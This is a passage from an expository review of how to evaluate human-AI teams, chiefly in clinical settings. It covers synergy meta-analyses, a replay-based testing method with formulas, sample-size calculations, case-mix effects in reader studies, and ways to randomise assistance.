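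The first of these averages uses 451 experiments, while the second uses only 54, with 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The experiments that did so may be unusual. Leaving out eight outliers reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The results also don't show that human-AI teams have got worse since 2024, because the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

Automation could have introduced errors, but the checks so far are reassuring. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. In a sample of 30 papers, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they regard this as a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

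In the 2024 review, only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of a task, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 data, dividing the task was associated with larger gains over the human alone and better results relative to the stronger of the two working alone. Other differences between the experiments could explain this, because the division of labour was not randomly assigned across them.

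A human and an AI can divide cases between them, as well as tasks. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. In it, an AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard accuracy measure, but its assistance did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. A hospital considering this would need to test the arrangement separately, because none of the three usual scores predicts its performance.

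A different criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Studies typically had one session with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. The median number of trials was 30. In the ten papers that included conditions with such feedback, teams in those conditions outperformed the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.12. Teams in conditions without feedback fell short by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

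The difference between teams with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its advice. With feedback, teams beat the better baseline by 0.30, and without it they fell short by 0.31. People may need to see where an explanation misled them before explanations become useful. But the 0.30 figure is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Even if feedback does cause synergy, people in many professions cannot get it quickly.

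Synergy is similarly scarce in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Single studies that report synergy also need care, because the result may depend on the questions chosen. Riedl and Weidmann checked this when they reanalysed the older advice experiment. They treated its questions as a sample from a larger pool, so the results had to hold for similar questions too. The synergy remained on two text-classification tasks but not on a logical reasoning task.

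### Testing a team that is already at work

An organisation that already uses a human-AI team sees how the team performs, but not how the human or the AI would have done alone. Finding out costs money. For example, an engineer may have to solve a problem again without a coding agent. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method for spending a limited budget on such repeats, called *replays*.

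Let *T* be the team's score on a task, *Y<sub>H</sub>* the score the human alone would have had, and *Y<sub>A</sub>* the score the AI alone would have had. With a bar for the average over all tasks, the team's gains over the two baselines are

$$\Delta_H = \overline{T}-\overline{Y}_H, \qquad \Delta_A = \overline{T}-\overline{Y}_A$$

The organisation keeps the team only if *Δ<sub>H</sub>* exceeds the threshold *δ<sub>H</sub>* and *Δ<sub>A</sub>* exceeds *δ<sub>A</sub>*. If both thresholds are zero, the team only has to do better than the human alone and the AI alone. A company might set *δ<sub>A</sub>* at two points if a smaller gain over the AI would not cover the cost of the staff.

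The method starts with a *pilot*, a small set of tasks that the team, the human alone and the AI alone all complete. The pilot gives a rough estimate of each gain and provides data for a statistical model that predicts each baseline's score from information about the task, *W*, such as how long it took or how many software tests failed. Comparing the predictions with the actual scores shows which kinds of task have scores that are hard to predict.

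The evaluator then gives every task in the main evaluation two replay probabilities, one for each baseline *j* (human or AI):

$$q_j(W) = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\, s_j(W)}{\eta\, d_j^2\, c_j(W)}}$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the expected squared error of the prediction, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the cost of the replay, and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the estimated distance between the gain and its threshold, adjusted slightly to stay above zero. The evaluator sets *η* to use up the budget and chooses the weights *λ<sub>j</sub>* to make the harder comparison as easy as possible to settle. Replays therefore go mainly to tasks that are hard to predict, tasks that cost little to replay, and comparisons where the estimated gain is close to its threshold. Other things being equal, a task that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be replayed. The method caps probabilities at 1 and keeps them above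 a fixed minimum.

A random draw with these probabilities decides which tasks to replay. Because the draw favours some tasks, a plain average of the replayed ones would be misleading. Khosravi and Huo correct for this by estimating the gain on each task as

$$\psi_j = T - m_j(W) - \frac{R_j}{q_j(W)}\big(Y_j - m_j(W)\big)$$

where *m<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted baseline score, and *R<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the team solved a task (*T* = 1), the model predicted 0.6 for the human alone, and the replay probability was 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If a replay shows that the human alone fails, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.4. Neither number is right for this task, where the true gain is 1. But the average over many draws is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 1, so the errors cancel out. This works however bad the predictions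 are, although bad predictions make the result less precise.

Finally, the evaluator averages these estimates and calculates a lower confidence bound for each gain:

$$L_j = \hat\Delta_j - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The hats mark estimates from the *n* tasks in the main evaluation, and *σ<sub>j</sub>* is the standard deviation of *ψ<sub>j</sub>*. The team passes only if both lower bounds exceed their thresholds, so running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false positive as it usually would. If one gain truly falls short, the team can pass only if that gain's lower bound still exceeds its threshold, which happens at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

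The method helps most when one comparison is much harder than the other. In simulations of that situation, it correctly detected that the team beat both baselines 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores the distance to the thresholds. When the comparisons were equally hard, the standard method detected this 44% of the time and the new method 39%. Replays also require a task that someone can do again, such as a radiologist reading an archived scan without AI. They don't work for surgery, because a surgeon cannot repeat an operation.

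### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo also checked whether the second baseline changes the conclusion in real data. They reanalysed two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. Clinicians and models gave a probability of disease, *p*, which was scored as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. Someone who gives a sick patient an 80% probability of disease scores 0.96. The table shows the gains multiplied by 100, with standard errors in brackets.

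| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, patient history hidden | +0.56 (0.26) | −1.75 (0.55) | 1,980 |
| X-ray, design 2, patient history shown | +0.24 (0.31) | −1.43 (0.63) | 1,977 |
| X-ray, design 3, patient history hidden | +1.85 (0.73) | −2.46 (0.91) | 875 |
| X-ray, design 3, patient history shown | +1.06 (0.76) | −1.57 (0.73) | 875 |
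| Melanoma, AI advice | +8.36 (1.07) | −2.06 (1.08) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | +7.13 (1.07) | −3.28 (1.08) | 1,508 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. The gain over clinicians alone is statistically clear in four settings, but could be zero in the two X-ray settings with patient history. An evaluator who compared only clinicians with and without AI would have approved the melanoma tool without learning that the model did better by itself. The six settings come from only two studies, so they are not independent confirmations. The scoring rule may also favour the models, because a clinician who usually makes the right diagnosis still loses points for stating it with too much or too little confidence.

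On one coding benchmark, by contrast, the agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, programmers alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Its developers designed it for collaboration, so the result shows that synergy is possible in programming but not that it is common. Khosravi and Huo could not apply their method to the benchmark because it requires all three results for each problem, and the developers published only overall pass rates.

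### The harder comparison sets the size of the study

The number of tasks depends mostly on how small a gain the study has to detect. Khosravi and Huo show that the following number is enough, to a good approximation:

$$n \geq \left(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}\right)^2 \max_{j}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{(\Delta_j-\delta_j)^2}$$

*α* is the accepted risk of wrongly passing the team, *β* is the accepted risk of failing a team that deserves to pass, and *z* is the matching point on the normal distribution. The formula uses *β*/2 because the team can fail either comparison. For an 80% chance of passing both, the formula sets the chance of passing each one at 90%.

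Suppose that a team is truly 8 percentage points more accurate than the human alone and 3 points more accurate than the AI alone, and that both thresholds are zero. Let the standard deviation of the difference in scores be 0.5, which means that the team and the baseline get different results on about a quarter of the tasks. With a 5% one-sided error, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.282. The comparisons then need:

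$$n_H = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.25}{0.08^2}\approx 335, \qquad n_A = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.25}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}380$$

The study therefore needs about 2,380 tasks. A study that compared the team only with the human alone would need about 240 for the same 80% chance of success. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so a study in which each operator decides many cases needs more tasks.

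The larger study does not require 2,380 unassisted human decisions, because people can repeat a random selection of the tasks while the AI, which can usually do so easily, repeats them all. Even if the predictions of human scores were poor, with an expected squared error of 0.2, having people repeat about 12% of the tasks (about 275) would be enough for the easier comparison.

### When the law requires a person

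Some researchers object that AI alone is the wrong baseline for medicine. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) argues that the practical question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, and that this comparison matches the legal requirement for human oversight. The EU's AI Act will require developers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene, as Strong and colleagues explain. Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) treats it as a human role because an AI "cannot bear responsibility".

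This is a good argument against requiring synergy for approval. If a hospital is not allowed to let the model decide, it gains nothing from learning that the model would pass a test that its doctors fail. A tool that makes doctors more accurate is worth having even if the model alone would do better.

The argument does not apply to services where AI alone is a real option, such as some in ophthalmology. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reviewed 109 reports on AI in eye care, and 20 of them evaluated workflows where the AI operated autonomously.

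A second objection comes from a reviewer of an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that people supervise AI to prevent rare but serious errors, and that average performance does not capture this benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including for this reason, even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They suggest weighting errors by how serious they are.

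Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI alone makes 40 errors, four of them disastrous, while the team makes 60 errors, one of them disastrous. If a disastrous error does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, the AI's errors do as much harm as 36 + 400 = 436 ordinary errors and the team's as much as 59 + 100 = 159, so the team is a much better choice even though it is less accurate.

But we need the AI-alone results to know whether people really catch the disasters, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In the advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people with AI advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. They still corrected some of the AI's errors, but fewer than their unassisted accuracy would suggest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also found that people's errors became more like the model's when they had its help,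 which makes people less useful as a check. Serious errors are also hard to study because they are rare. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall from four disasters per 1,000 cases to one would take roughly 4,800 cases.

Testing the AI alone makes sense even where nobody is allowed to deploy it that way. Comparing its results with those of the human and AI together shows how much of the model's accuracy is lost in use and which of its errors the operators catch. It also shows lawmakers roughly how much requiring a human decision improves or worsens the results. The test usually takes little extra work, since the researchers already have the cases.

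The result can still overstate the model's performance if the model receives written cases whose facts someone has already selected, as in the trial with 50 physicians. AI alone is a realistic alternative only if the model is tested with the information it would have without a clinician's help.

Synergy also leaves out considerations that may matter more than a few points of accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists legal compliance, accountability and limited resources among them. It adds that a team can beat both baselines on average while doing worse for some groups of people, and that constantly monitoring the AI can wear out the operator.

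### Saving time without losing accuracy

A team can be worthwhile if it reaches the same accuracy with less work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues, in which human-AI teams checked whether cancer patients might be eligible for clinical trials. The teams matched the accuracy of manual chart review in much less time. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, a language model sorted some research papers and people checked the rest. This cut the number of papers needing manual work by about 80%. The F1 score, which combines the share of selected papers that are relevant and the share of relevant papers that are found, was 0.96 out of 1.

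The human alone is the natural baseline for time, because a human working with an AI is almost always slower than the AI alone. The AI alone is still a relevant baseline for accuracy. If it is as accurate as the team, an organisation that is allowed to automate the task could save the remaining human time too.

Evaluators also have to show that accuracy is equal, because a small study may miss a real difference. They usually use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they decide in advance how much accuracy the organisation would give up for the time saved, then check that the loss is smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5% one-sided error and 80% power, ruling out a loss of five percentage points takes about 620 tasks if accuracy is truly equal, and ruling out a loss of two points takes about 3,860.

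Time measurements must include all the work that the AI creates. Strong and colleagues found that clinicians spend time checking outputs, resolving disagreements, dealing with false alarms and documenting their reasons. A tool that cuts the reading time for each scan by a minute can still lengthen the working day if one scan in eight produces a false alarm that takes ten minutes to clear up.

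## Choosing the tasks, the people and the setting

After setting the comparisons, evaluators choose who will make the decisions, on which cases and under what conditions. These choices limit where the result applies. A hospital that relies on another hospital's study assumes that its own doctors, patients and software are similar enough to those in the study.

### Four settings

Evaluators can choose among four settings, which keep different parts of the loop.

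| Setting | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived cases on a screen | The operator's response to the model's output | Gathering the facts, the consequences and often the usual mix of cases | Operators' time |
| Simulated encounters | The operator's questions too, and their effect on what the model is told | Real patients or customers, and the consequences | Operators' time, plus building and checking the simulation |
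| Real cases, with the assisted decision recorded but not acted on | Real people and facts as they arrive | The consequences of the assisted decision | Extra work for staff during normal service |
| Live service | The whole loop, including consequences | Control over which cases arrive | Risk to the people concerned, and a long follow-up |

Archived cases work well for testing how a model assists radiologists, because the model will receive the same kind of scan in service. They work less well for family doctors, because whoever wrote up the case has already chosen which facts to include. When several clinicians judge the same archived cases with and without a model, researchers call the experiment a *reader study*. If nobody acts on the assisted decisions, as in a Nigerian study of treatment plans, patients' later health can't show whether those decisions were good, so someone has to judge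 them on paper. Only live trials can show whether assistance changes what happens to patients.

Evaluators rarely run randomised trials. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial, while 148 had some other prospective test and 144 a retrospective one.

### Tasks that stand in for the decision

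The cheapest studies replace the decision with a *proxy task*, an easier exercise that researchers hope will predict how people decide. For example, researchers comparing ways to explain a model's advice often ask people to predict the model's answer from the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real decisions.

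Their two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same question: does fat make up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on this plate? A simulated AI answered with 75% accuracy and gave one of two kinds of explanation. *Inductive* explanations showed four similar plates, and *deductive* explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations received each kind for half the questions.

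| | Proxy task, inductive | Proxy task, deductive | Decision task, inductive | Decision task, deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| People who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy where the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the inductive explanations in the proxy task but the deductive ones in the decision task. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations in the proxy task, but in the decision task people caught more of the AI's errors with the inductive kind. A developer who relied on ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanations that helped people catch fewer errors.

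Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or skip it. A third experiment supports this. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the inductive explanations, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention, so evaluators who ask operators to comment as they work may be changing how closely those operators attend to the explanations.

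The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the accuracy difference is based on six AI errors per person, and nothing important depended on the answers. The experiments also didn't show synergy. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, far more often than without AI (46%) but no more often than the AI alone (75%).

Later work mostly agrees that proxy results are unreliable, but disagrees about whether they are useless. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concluded that researchers had not yet established how proxy tasks relate to real use. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends prediction tasks as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that doesn't help people predict the model is unlikely to improve their decisions. Prediction tasks are a reasonable way to discard bad explanations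 early, but passing them is not a reason to adopt an explanation.

The problem extends beyond explanations. People often miss targets that appear rarely, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) tested whether having people sign a pledge would reduce these misses. The pledge helped when people searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms for cancer.

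### The same analysts with a different result

Even a study with the real task and real professionals can mislead. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), fraud analysts reviewed an online retailer's transactions that its model was unsure about and accepted or declined each payment. They were much less accurate when they saw the model's risk score than when they saw the transaction data alone, and explanations of the score recovered much of the lost accuracy.

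In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen. The first study had raised the share of fraudulent payments to 50%, and the second kept the actual 15%. Analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and the researchers counted lost revenue as well as errors.

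This time the risk score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51. Adding explanations didn't improve accuracy further, and it slowed the analysts down. Accuracy was similar even when the explanations were based on irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with the real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

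Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show which change mattered. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because 15% of the payments were fraudulent. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

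### How the mix of cases changes what operators learn

Researchers often add positive cases to a study because rare ones would take too long to collect at their natural rate. At a cancer rate of 1%, for example, a study needs 10,000 cases to include 100 cancers. But adding positive cases changes the mix, which affects how often the model's alerts are right.

Suppose a detector has 90% *sensitivity*, so it flags 90% of positive cases, and 90% *specificity*, so it correctly leaves 90% of negative cases unflagged. If *π* is the share of cases that are positive, then

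$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\pi \times 0.9}{\pi \times 0.9 + (1-\pi)\times 0.1}$$

For 1,000 cases, this gives:

| | 50% positive | 15% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 135 | 9 |
| False alerts | 50 | 85 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| Positive cases missed | 50 | 15 | 1 |
| Share of unflagged cases that are negative | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |

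The detector is 90% accurate in every column, but how much operators learn to trust its alerts depends on how common positive cases are. In a laboratory where half the cases are positive, an operator who accepts every alert is right nine times out of ten. If she does the same in a service where 1% are positive, she is wrong 11 times out of 12. She may then start to dismiss alerts after a glance, including some of the nine correct ones.

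Psychologists call this habituation the "cry wolf" effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can also reduce trust and slow people's responses. The size of the effect is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that some driving-simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

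Results from a static benchmark are easy to correct for the mix of cases. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the formula converts a result measured with 50% positive cases into the result expected with 1%. The correction fails for a human-AI team if the operators' own sensitivity and specificity change with the mix.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found large differences of this kind. The study used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists had already read the images once in ordinary screening. For the study, radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. In both rounds, each pair discussed any images that either reader had flagged.

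| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many did and became more willing to suspect it. At 67% specificity, a screening programme would call back a third of the healthy women it screened.

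The choice of baseline reverses the apparent effect of the AI. Compared with unaided readers in the study, readers with AI found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Compared with the original screening, they found more cancers and raised more false alarms. Neither comparison shows what the AI would do in routine use. The case mix may not explain the whole gap between the two baselines, because different radiologists did the original screening, and they could see biopsy histories and symptoms that the study's readers were not shown.

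Earlier work on breast screening showed that a benefit found in a test may not appear in everyday use. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them cancers, with and without software that marked suspicious spots. The software raised sensitivity from 32% to 42%, but it also raised recalls of women without cancer from 17% to 24%. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reported on a study of such software in everyday use, which covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists and found no improvement on any measure of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the disappointing results to false prompts, which the commercial systems produced once or twice per case.

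Some studies include no negative cases. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists read 76 scans, knowing that each contained exactly one cancer. Such a study can test whether AI helps people locate a tumour, but not whether it makes them suspect tumours in healthy women.

An evaluator who can't use the natural mix of cases can at least avoid misleading operators about it, for example by letting them practise with the model on ordinary cases first. The feedback operators get must also match real use. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that people usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but can become less reluctant, depending on whether they learn after each case if they were right.

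Airports add test cases to live screening. Software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and the airport can measure how many they catch (described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A hospital could similarly mix archived scans into a radiologist's list, as long as no test result entered a patient's record.

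### Simulated consultations

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested diagnosis by having 13 family doctors in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients. A language model played the patients, with instructions to answer only what the doctor asked. A separate AI assistant, which had no access to the case description, listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested further questions and examinations.

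For each consultation, a computer decided at random whether the doctor would see the assistant, which resulted in 140 consultations with it and 120 without. Doctors then named up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors judged the answers without knowing which consultations had been assisted.

After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors gave at least one correct diagnosis in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctors' first-named diagnosis, the gain was estimated at 9.2 points but may have been zero. Doctors with the assistant did not clearly outperform the assistant alone, so the study doesn't establish synergy.

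The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who didn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. Without the background run, an evaluator might have blamed the assistant for all 29 mistakes.

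The assistant appeared to help most with difficult cases, raising scores by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowering them by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong, and only about three doctors attempted each case without it. A case can look hard because those three doctors were unlucky, and the assisted doctors will then look better by comparison. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the larger benefit on hard cases as a hypothesis.

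The overall gain would probably be smaller in a clinic. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and barred doctors from consulting guidelines, the internet or colleagues. One of the three researchers works for the assistant's maker. The assistant ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025, and current models are much stronger. The virtual patients strayed from their role in 16 of the 260 consultations, but excluding those barely changed the result.

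The 260 consultations took a total of about 25 hours of doctors' time. That is very little for a test of the whole conversation, though it doesn't include the work of building the virtual clinic and judging the answers.

### Optional use in a working hospital

A live service is the most realistic setting, but it may not give a clear answer. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examined X-rays from emergency patients at one centre. In November 2023, radiologists wrote their reports without AI. In February 2024, they could choose to consult fracture-detection software. The researchers later ran the software on the November images, and a specialist determined which fractures were real.

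| | November 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 621 | 567 |
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 89% (no AI) | 90% (optional AI) |
| Sensitivity of the software alone | 88% | 94% |

The two months involved different patients, so we can't conclude from these results that the software was excellent and the radiologists failed to benefit from it. The software's own sensitivity rose by almost six points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Gurabi and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement once the software became part of the workflow, but the software analysed the images by itself in both months, so the radiologists' access to it can't have made it more sensitive. A likelier reason is that February's fractures were easier to detect. If they were also easier for people, the radiologists should have improved without any help, and despite their one-point gain they may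 have done worse with the software than they would have without it.

The February comparison between radiologists and software is sounder, because both read the same images. The software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. But nobody recorded when a radiologist opened the software's output. For each of the 57 fractures, the radiologist may have rejected the software's correct advice or never seen it, and these problems call for different remedies.

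The second explanation is plausible. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants in a search experiment could choose to display the computer's marks, but few did.

### What must match the intended use

A study only needs to match the workplace where a difference could change how people use the model. The best general check is to compare the operators' unaided score in the study with their record at work. If the two differ, as they did for the Swedish mammograms, something about the study has changed the operators' behaviour even without the model.

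The measured benefit of AI can depend on the participants' skill and their training with the model. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents by 4.7 points and senior residents by 8.7, but the 2-point gain for consultants could be due to chance. A study of residents would therefore overstate the benefit for a department staffed by consultants. Evaluators can detect a skill mismatch by checking whether the gain varies with experience, and too little training by checking whether scores with the model rise over the first cases while unaided scores stay level.

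**Incentives.** Unlike a doctor worried about harming a patient, an online participant may mainly want to finish. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers and found that only 47 mentioned a bonus on top of basic pay. Participants on a flat fee can earn it fastest by accepting whatever the model recommends. Signs of this are very short decision times and equal reliance on right and wrong advice.

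**Time pressure.** Consultations in the Madrid study took 364 seconds on average with the assistant and 329 without it. A clinic with fixed appointments may not have the extra 35 seconds. If operators take longer per case in a study than at work, a second run with a realistic time limit will show how much of the gain remains.

The test interface should give operators the same options they have in service and show them the advice at the same point in the task. In Kunar's study, people missed fewer targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks appeared at once, with no increase in false alarms. Leaving out an option can also hide an effect. The fraud analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the risk score and 2.2% with it, but the first study could not detect this reduction because its screen had no escalation button. Evaluators can see such differences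 by logging what operators open and when.

Withholding reference works or earlier scans that operators normally use usually lowers the human-alone score and makes the model look more useful. If the model's suggestions mostly repeat what the operator could find in a guideline, the gain will shrink once both groups can look things up. A study can measure this directly by adding a third group that has the usual sources but no model.

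**The model.** *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of the studies it reviewed used a simulated AI. Researchers choose where a simulated AI makes errors, whereas real errors may be harder to spot or may cluster in cases that people also find difficult. Even with a real model, an update can change which errors operators see, so a study should report the exact version and the instructions sent with each case. Evaluators can check whether a later version differs by running it on the study's original cases, where a different score suggests that the model has changed. If the version is held fixed and the score changes only on new cases, this suggests that the cases have changed.

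## Assigning assistance, setting the sample size and reporting

After choosing the tasks, people and setting, an evaluator should randomly assign which operators get the model's help on which cases. If operators could choose, enthusiasts might use the model and sceptics might not, and the comparison would partly measure differences between the two groups.

### Four ways to assign assistance

| Assignment | What it protects against | What it costs | Signs of carry-over or contamination |
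|---|---|---|---|
| **By case:** each operator has the model for a random share of cases | Differences between operators | Operators may apply what the model taught them to unaided cases | Unaided scores change as operators see more advice |
| **By operator:** some people always have the model and others never do | Carry-over from assisted to unaided cases | More operators, and colleagues may share advice | Logs show access in the unaided group, or its scores drift towards the assisted group's |
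| **By site:** whole clinics or offices have the model or do not | Sharing between colleagues | Few units, which may differ from the start | Rosters show staff working at both kinds of site |
| **Crossover:** every operator works with and without the model, with a gap between | Differences between operators and, if the cases are the same, between cases | Twice the operators' time, and dropouts | The average over both sessions depends on which condition came first |

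Assignment by case needs the fewest operators. The Madrid study of simulated consultations used it, so a gifted diagnostician could raise the average scores both with and without assistance. But if the assistant has twice reminded a doctor to ask about recent travel, she may remember to ask in a later unassisted case, which raises the unaided score and makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

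*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes two field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis designed to measure carry-over, the effect of AI help on people's later work without it. In one, novices had AI help during training only, during the later diagnoses only, during both or not at all, with 84 people in each group. Comparing those who had AI only in training with those who never had it shows how training with AI affects later unaided diagnosis. In the other experiment, one group diagnosed 15 cases with AI and then 15 without, while another diagnosed all 30 without. A difference between the groups on the last 15 cases is carry-over, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. An evaluator who assigns assistance by case can make the same comparison by adding a small group that never has the model.

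Assignment by operator avoids this problem but allows contamination, in which the unaided group gets some of the model's help. Operators may discuss the model's output with unaided colleagues, or a software fault may give the unaided group access. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a trial of Penda Health's AI Consult, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the unaided group access to the tool. Contamination usually makes the groups more alike, which hides part of the benefit. Assignment by site reduces contamination and is the natural choice for a tool that changes everyone's work, such as software that reorders an emergency department's queue.

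### Crossovers and what the gap can clear

In a typical crossover, half the operators start with the model and half without, and they swap after a gap. The gap matters most when they see the same cases again. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, recommends at least four weeks. However, participants can drop out during the gap. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a crossover with a 28-day gap in which 68 people enrolled and only 51 came back for the second session.

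Swapping the order cancels the effect of practice but not of carry-over. Suppose operators score 70% without the model, the model adds 10 points, and everyone does 2 points better in the second session because of practice. The table shows the scores with and without a 4-point carry-over from the model to later unaided work.

| | First session | Second session | Gain with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
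| Without the model first | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| With the model first, no carry-over | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| With the model first, carry-over | 80 | 76 | 4 |

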